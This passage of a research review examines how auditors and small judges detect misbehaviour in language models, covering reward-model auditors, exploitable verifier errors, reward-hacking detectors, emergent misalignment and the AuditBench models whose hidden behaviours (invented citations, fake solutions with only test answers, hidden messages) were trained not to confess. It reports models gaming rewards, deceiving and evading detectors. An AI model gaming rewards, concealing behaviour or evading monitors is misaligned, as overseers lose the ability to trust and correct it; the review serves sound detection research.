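The changing opponent is another possible cause. When Beigi and colleagues weakened the hacker's incentive to avoid detection by lowering λ_A from 0.5 to 0.1, the average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75. It fell to 0.77 when they stored 250 old exploits instead of 1,000. But they tested these auditors on familiar types of exploit, so the averages don't show that a changing opponent helps with new types.

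Research on reward models also supports adversarial training, but it doesn't show how much a variety of attacks helps. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search for poor replies that a reward model overrates. Each round added about 1,000 of these replies to the training data, and after two rounds the search no longer succeeded, though a different search might. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models trained with a combination of adversarial methods to one with no adversarial training. A judge preferred the chat models produced with the adversarially trained reward models, and those chat models moved less from their starting point.

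Several experiments could separate the three explanations:

- **The opponent:** Train another auditor on the same number of exploits from a hacker that no longer changes. If variety is what helps, this auditor should lose more on unfamiliar types than on familiar ones.
- **Similar settings:** Put a known exploit in a new format, such as sycophancy in a code review, and have the same model write good and exploitative replies of equal length. If detection disappears, the auditor had learned the format, the length or the writer.
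- **A shared sign:** Remove one candidate direction from the reward model's activations. Detection should then fall in all three settings, and removing a direction for style or length should do much less damage.

### Exploitable and random errors

An auditor that adjusts a reward will make mistakes, and their effect depends on whether the model being trained can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) and concluded that whether the model can learn to cause errors matters more than how often the verifier makes them.

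An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one ρ⁺, a difference of

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If the verifier accepts half of all wrong answers at random and rejects no right ones, J is 0.5. The signal is half as strong, but right answers still get more reward on average, so training usually slows down without changing direction. Because the errors are random, the model can't get more of them by changing its behaviour.

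An exploitable error depends on something the model can produce, such as a particular phrase. Wrong answers with that feature earn the full reward, so training makes the feature more common and the error rate rises. An error that was rare in a test before training can end up affecting nearly every output.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic. With a perfect verifier, the model answered 85.6% of test questions correctly. With a verifier that accepted a random half of wrong answers, it reached 82.2%. When the verifier accepted any answer containing one particular word, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model adopted a style of answer that went with the word and stopped calculating properly. Accuracy was 64.3% when the verifier rewarded a different word that fitted easily into correct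 solutions. When the verifier rewarded the first word only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

In the same study, a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low stopped the model from improving beyond a certain level. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to give answers that were off in that direction.

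Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues found a similar difference in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026), using a 4-billion-parameter model that explains access-control decisions. Software could compute exactly which reasons mattered for each decision. One imperfect verifier did not penalise irrelevant reasons, so the model learned to add them. Its score from that verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The damage went in the same direction in all ten repeat runs, but its size varied. Random verifier errors only weakened the training signal.

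Random errors still lower performance. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and the drop can be larger when training time is limited.

AUROC is therefore an incomplete guide to how well an auditor will work as part of a reward, because it does not measure whether the model in training can exploit the auditor's mistakes. Training the auditor against a hacker is useful because it can expose exploitable mistakes before the auditor is used.

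The auditor stays fixed during the later training, so the model could still find blind spots that the hacker missed. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether fixed detectors stay accurate when training penalises whatever they flag. A detector based on word frequencies became unreliable as the coding model changed its wording, with the detector's AUROC on passing solutions falling from 0.96 to 0.14. A detector that read the model's activations remained accurate, and training with a strong penalty from it cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. A detector that used the code's structure and fixed values also remained accurate, so a detector can be hard to evade without reading activations. Jiang and colleagues did not test attacks designed for a particular detector.

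Such attacks can succeed even after adversarial training. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, false approvals during reinforcement learning fell from an average of 655 to 42 after researchers trained judges on inputs known to fool them. A new search then found other inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31% of the time.

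## Small judges of other models' behaviour

The auditor in the previous section worked from a reward model's activations, but someone auditing a commercial model from outside usually sees only its replies. Most of these may look harmless even if the model has a bad tendency. In 2026, two projects trained small verifiers, one with 2 billion parameters and the other with 146 million, to detect such tendencies from text alone.

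Each verifier did better than a much larger judge in one comparison. Both comparisons measured whether the verifier could identify which model or prompt had produced a reply, a different skill from judging whether the reply is bad.

### A judge trained on secure and insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On tasks unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. The effect is a convenient test for an auditor because the training is known to be bad, but only some replies show signs of it.

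In May 2026, the independent developer burnssa used the same data to make both a misaligned model and a judge. Burnssa fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 12B on 5,000 examples of insecure code and, as a control, another on 5,000 examples of secure code. According to *gemma3-12b-betley-secure-evaluatee*, the two models had the same prompts, settings and amount of training, and differed only in the code they learned to write.

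The judge was Gemma-2-2B, trained on about 1,800 examples left over from the same dataset. It learned to return 100 for insecure code and 0 for secure code, without a rationale. The labels came from the dataset, so no teacher was involved.

The developer wanted a specialised judge because large judges had missed mild cases. In earlier experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the developer had mixed bad medical advice into the training data. When 5% of the advice was bad, the models' activations shifted 28% as far as they did when all of it was bad. Language models that judged the replies detected little until at least half of the advice was bad.

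Those experiments also produced a set of questions that revealed subtle differences between models. Many of the questions offer a choice or a mild excuse for taking a risk. For example, one is whether deli meat is safe during pregnancy if it looks fresh, and another is whether someone selling a car should tell the insurer about a minor collision.

On these questions, the code-trained judge gave higher scores to the misaligned model than to the control. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, rated the same replies and did not distinguish the two models. Neither did Gemma-2-2B before its training. The misaligned model seldom recommended anything plainly dangerous, but more often described risks differently, sometimes late in the reply. On replies of this kind, Sonnet gave both models 15, while the small judge gave the misaligned model 47 and the control 12.

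The overall difference was statistically significant but small. By the usual convention, a small effect means the judge would score the misaligned model's reply above the control's in roughly 56 to 64% of random pairs. An effect of that size is too weak for judging a single reply, but it could reveal a difference between two models over hundreds of replies.

### Why the control had to be fine-tuned too

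If the developer had compared the misaligned model with the original Gemma 3 12B, a judge could have told the two apart by recognising the effects of fine-tuning, without learning anything about misalignment. Fine-tuning on thousands of code examples can change the tone, length and formatting of a model's responses, whether or not the code is secure.

An earlier version of the judge had failed in this way. The developer trained it on replies from ten models whose training data contained different amounts of bad medical advice, along with measurements of how far each model's activations had shifted. The first results were impressive, but the judge later flagged code from the misaligned code model no more often than code from the control, a model trained on secure code. On the everyday questions, it flagged the control more often.

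The developer also tried adding good and bad medical advice to the code examples, hoping the variety would make the judge more general. The new judge did about as well on code but much worse on the everyday questions. The secure and insecure code examples answer matched prompts, but the good and bad medical examples differed in style as well as content. The added data hurt because it let the judge tell the labels apart by style, much as the prompt detectors learned the formats of their datasets.

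The matched control doesn't rule out every shortcut. Training on secure code may make a model more cautious or more long-winded, and the judge could respond to that. The judge and the models it tested were also trained on different parts of the same dataset, and the Gemma judge did better on a Gemma model than the developer's other judge, which is based on Llama 3.2 3B. A test on a misaligned model from another family, trained on other data, would show how much the judge's performance depends on these similarities.

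### A flaw the judge had never seen

The developer also tested the judge on SecurityEval, a set of programming tasks likely to elicit insecure solutions. The misaligned model and the control each wrote code for every task. The small judge gave the misaligned model's code the worse score about 66% of the time, compared with 64% for Sonnet.

These figures overstate how well the small judge did, because the control also wrote insecure code. The secure examples in the dataset contain placeholder credentials, such as the password "password", which the control had learned to write and the judge had learned to accept. Sonnet flagged these credentials as a security risk, and this was counted as an error because the code came from the control.

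In a more serious case, the control's code contained a type of vulnerability missing from the dataset. None of the examples used "eval" or "exec", two functions that run text as a program and can let an attacker run commands. Sonnet correctly flagged the code, but both small judges scored it as secure.

One example can't show how often the judge misses unfamiliar flaws, but the failure is consistent with its training, because the labels did not explain why code was insecure. VulnLLM-R learned from larger models' reasoning and generalised to unseen classes of flaw. However, it was also larger than the judge and trained specifically to detect vulnerabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning helped.

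The judge transferred from code to advice but not from one code flaw to another. This can happen because separating the models' advice only requires some average difference between their replies, while catching a particular flaw requires recognising that flaw.

### AuditBench

A more realistic test is whether the judge helps an auditor discover what is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for this purpose, made up of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version defers to users who are wrong, another favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and a third invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

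Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents that describe the model behaving that way. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when questioned before any further training, the models trained on documents confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. Further training taught the models not to confess, and the more effective of its two forms reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

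The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the target over many turns and then lists ten possible behaviours. Another model checks whether any of them matches the target's real behaviour. Each combination of target and tools gets 16 runs. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Additional tools often failed to help. One tool returns a second reply after shifting the target's activations towards honesty. It lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. Another tool shows the agent how the target continues plain text outside the chat format. The agent never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and the success rate barely changed. When a second model generated many varied texts for the target to continue, the rate rose to 58.0%.

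Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool may produce good evidence, but the agent still has to use the tool, separate the evidence from noise and work out which behaviour explains it. The last step can be the hardest. In one case, a tool showed that the target model was processing information about the input formats of programming contests. This pointed towards its hidden behaviour, which was to write fake solutions containing only the expected test answers. The agent asked general questions about coding and did not find the behaviour.

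### The small judge as a tool

In June 2026, burnssa's developer account of the judge moved to this benchmark, with Claude Sonnet as the auditing agent.

 The agent could send any reply from the target to the judge and get back a score for how misaligned it was.

The judge's training on code did not transfer well enough to these conversations, so the developer trained it further on 413 short exchanges that Sonnet 4.5 had scored. The exchanges came from models with four of the 14 behaviours: loyalty to Russia, invented citations, self-promotion, and writing reward functions that a model could exploit. On held-out exchanges, the correlation between the judge's scores and Sonnet's rose from about zero to 0.48. The judge's AUROC for predicting whether a hidden behaviour had appeared was 0.77.

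This second stage is distillation. The first judge had learned from the dataset's own labels and could pick up differences that Sonnet missed. The second stage rewarded the judge for agreeing with Sonnet, which was also running the audit, so the judge was probably less likely to catch what Sonnet missed.

The agent used the judge in every audit, six or seven times on average, but mostly to confirm what it already suspected. It made its first call 27% of the way through an audit, and 98% of the calls it chose to make scored a single reply that it had just obtained while testing its own idea. The developer then told the agent to use the judge early to narrow down the possibilities. After that, the first call came 15% of the way through, and the number of calls rose to about 16.

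With this instruction, the success rate was 60%, compared with 48% without the judge. The sample was small, and the difference could be due to chance. These rates are not comparable with the 35.5% and 58.0% above, because this test used a stronger model as the agent and only a selection of the behaviours.

### What remained with more runs

The developer repeated the comparison on five behaviours, with 25 runs each, and the overall gain disappeared. The gain was likely to shrink somewhat, because the developer had chosen behaviours on which the judge seemed to have an effect in the small sample, and choosing this way favours results that are partly due to luck.

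The judge's effect varied by behaviour. It significantly improved detection of the exploitable reward functions, which the agent often missed on its own, but significantly reduced detection of the loyalty to Russia, which the agent usually found without help. In the second case, the judge seemed to draw the agent away from a correct idea, as some of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested had done. Both behaviours were in the judge's training data, so training on a behaviour did not ensure that the judge would help the agent detect it.

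The gain on reward functions could mean that the judge helps whenever the agent struggles, or that it helps only on behaviours it was trained on. To distinguish between these explanations, the developer added two behaviours that were missing from the judge's training: faking solutions to programming problems and hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data. The success rate fell by 16 points on the first and rose by 4 points on the second.

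With 25 runs, 16 points is four audits and 4 points is one. The agent alone succeeded in about eight of the 25, so a difference of at least four audits would occur about a third of the time even if the judge had no effect. The result gives no evidence that the judge helps with unfamiliar behaviours, but it doesn't show that the judge harms the audit either.

The developer gives more weight to a comparison with invented citations, a behaviour from the training data. Without the judge, the agent found invented citations in roughly 32% of runs, about as often as it found the fake solutions. Adding the judge raised the rate for invented citations by 16 points. The judge's effect therefore differed by 32 points between the two behaviours, or eight audits. A difference that large would occur by chance a little less than one time in ten. This favours the explanation that the judge helps only on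 trained behaviours, but a few more runs could overturn it.

The judge's output may also be of limited value because it is a single number, while the agent has to name the behaviour. The agent can infer from a high score that something is wrong with a reply, but not what, so it may learn little if it has already obtained a suspicious reply.

Broader training can help a tool work on new behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 models to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of added weights that makes such a model describe its own behaviour. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs on the AuditBench models, which they had not used in training, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. This is only one point above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool in the revised paper.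 The method needs access to the target's weights, so it can't replace a judge that reads a closed model's replies.

### Why a cheap judge saved no money

Scoring a text with the judge can cost as little as one three-thousandth of what it costs with Sonnet. The judge accounted for only 0.01 to 0.02% of the cost of these audits, while the Sonnet agent accounted for 97 to 99% and the target model for most of the rest. Each audit cost about $0.50, and the whole project, with around 700 audits, cost $520.

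A small judge can therefore save money here only by shortening the audit. If every round cost the same, cutting one of the agent's 40 or so rounds would save more than a hundred times what the judge costs. But the number of rounds did not fall when the agent could use the judge freely. When the developer required the agent to use the judge early, the number of rounds rose from about 40 to 48, and the cost of an audit increased by 17%.

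The saving would be larger if the judge replaced the expensive model instead of assisting it. For example, the judge could score every reply from a deployed model and send only the suspicious ones to a larger judge. The developer did not test this.

### Detecting a condition and detecting a behaviour

*Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, July 2026) distinguishes the condition under which a model wrote a reply (exposure) from whether the behaviour being tested appears in the text (manifestation). Tests of such judges often combine the two. For example, a researcher testing a flattery detector may instruct a model to flatter and label every resulting reply as flattering. But the model may ignore the instruction, so the label records only exposure.

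Shin tested a 146-million-parameter auditor, trained from scratch in 14 hours on one graphics processor. Large models from several companies supplied about 813,000 training examples. Each example pairs a reply with a label for whether the reply was consistent with the considerations behind it, which were drawn out by a series of neutral follow-up questions. The auditor predicts the label from the reply alone. It was right on 90.7% of held-out examples, but these came from the same process as the training data.

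The main test used 720 replies from chatbots playing a companion. Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each answered 120 sets of questions twice, once with a prompt that encouraged one of three traits (sycophancy, making the user dependent or inventing shared memories) and once with a prompt that asked for honesty. Everything else in each pair was the same. A large judge model then decided which replies showed the trait, and found it in 61.4% of those written under a trait prompt.

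The auditor's original outputs did worse than chance on this test. Shin therefore kept the auditor's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations of replies from two of the chatbots, then tested the classifier on replies from the third. This tests transfer to a new chatbot but not to a new trait, since all three traits appeared in the training data.

The comparison model was another large judge, which answered yes or no without training on the task. The auditor had a higher AUROC than the judge on the condition (0.804 against 0.718) but a lower one on the behaviour (0.690 against 0.811).

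### How far the two labels can differ

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often two such labels agree, using models that receive either an honest or a deceptive instruction. If the two instructions are equally common, the label "the instruction was deceptive" matches "the model lied" at the rate

½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where d is the share of replies in which the model lies under each instruction. The labels agree completely only if the model always lies when told to and never otherwise. In the experiments there, detectors trained on the instruction did not consistently rank real lies above honest answers.

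The same formula applies to Shin's test. The published counts imply that 221 of the 360 replies under a trait prompt showed the trait, as did 4 of the 360 under the honest prompt, so the label for the prompt and the label for the trait agree on about 80% of replies. A yes-or-no judge that recognised the traits perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.80 at identifying which kind of prompt was used, because it would answer "no" to the 139 replies that count as positive but don't show the trait. The auditor's 0.804 is slightly higher.

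Most of the disagreement comes from Claude Haiku, which showed the trait in only 15 of its 240 replies. The auditor still scored 0.657 when predicting the condition from Haiku's replies, while the large judge was at chance, with 0.508. Apparently the prompt leaves a faint trace in the reply even when the behaviour doesn't appear. Shin suggests that the auditor detects this trace while the large judge relies on the content. The trace could come from the wording of these particular prompts, in which case it might disappear with different ones.

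### The effect of the answer format

The first comparison also favoured the auditor, which returned a score while the judge could only answer yes or no. AUROC gives half credit when a reply that shows a trait and one that doesn't get the same score. If the judge puts the chance of the trait at 40% for the first reply and 10% for the second, it answers "no" to both and gets half credit. With scores, it would get full credit for ranking them correctly.

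Shin removed this difference in two ways. In one, the judge also returned a score, based on the probability it gave to "yes". In the other, the auditor had to give a verdict too. The table shows the AUROC in each case.

| Output | Condition, auditor | Condition, judge | Behaviour, auditor | Behaviour, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor scores, judge gives verdicts | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.811 |
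| Both give scores | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Both give verdicts | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.660 | 0.811 |

When the formats match, the small auditor no longer clearly leads the large judge on the condition. The remaining differences, 0.031 in the judge's favour and 0.018 in the auditor's, are within the margins of error. On the behaviour, the judge leads clearly in every row. Whatever the format, the auditor does about 0.17 to 0.24 better relative to the judge on the condition than on the behaviour.

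The version with scores changed the question as well as the format. Originally, the judge had to say whether the trait appeared, even when Shin graded its answer against the condition. The version with scores gave it a separate question about the condition, so its improvement from 0.718 to 0.834 could come from either change.

The comparison also favours the auditor because its classifier had training examples from the same test, while the judge had none. The behaviour labels came from another large judge, so part of the larger model's lead may be agreement between similar models. Shin describes the ranking on behaviour as provisional until people have checked the labels.

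### Using both verifiers

The two verifiers made different mistakes, so Shin tried combining their verdicts on the behaviour. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Rule for flagging a reply | Trait replies flagged | Flags that were correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge | 71.6 | 98.8 | 0.4 |
| Auditor | 67.1 | 55.1 | 24.8 |
| Either one flags it | 88.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Both flag it | 50.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

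Adding the auditor's flags to the judge's caught 37 of the 64 trait replies that the judge had missed but added 123 false alarms, so only about 23% of the additional flags were correct. That rate could be acceptable for a first screen if a person or a stronger model checked the flagged replies.

The large judge might do better alone with a lower threshold. Its scores ranked replies much more accurately than the auditor's (AUROC 0.958 against 0.690), so it could probably catch more of the missed replies with fewer false alarms, though Shin did not report this comparison. The auditor's advantage would then be its low cost, if it ran first and the large judge checked only the replies it flagged. But this setup would miss about a third of the trait replies.

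### What the code-trained judge had detected

Shin's distinction also applies to the Gemma-2-2B judge. In the test on everyday questions, success meant scoring the misaligned model higher than the control. This measures whether a judge can detect the condition, here the data a model was trained on. But Sonnet was asked to rate how misaligned each reply was, so a low rating is correct for sound advice, even from a misaligned model.

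The answer format may also have contributed. Sonnet gave many replies the same score of 15, while the small judge gave finer scores. Sonnet might have separated the models better if it had compared two replies directly and chosen the one more likely to come from the misaligned model.

Detecting the condition a model was trained under can still help an auditor decide whether the model deserves a closer look, since the bad behaviour may be too rare to appear in a sample of replies. But a filter that blocks harmful replies, or a reward that penalises them, has to detect the behaviour itself. A judge that responds to traces of training would block harmless replies from a model with those traces and could let through harmful ones from a model without them, as happened with the control's insecure code.
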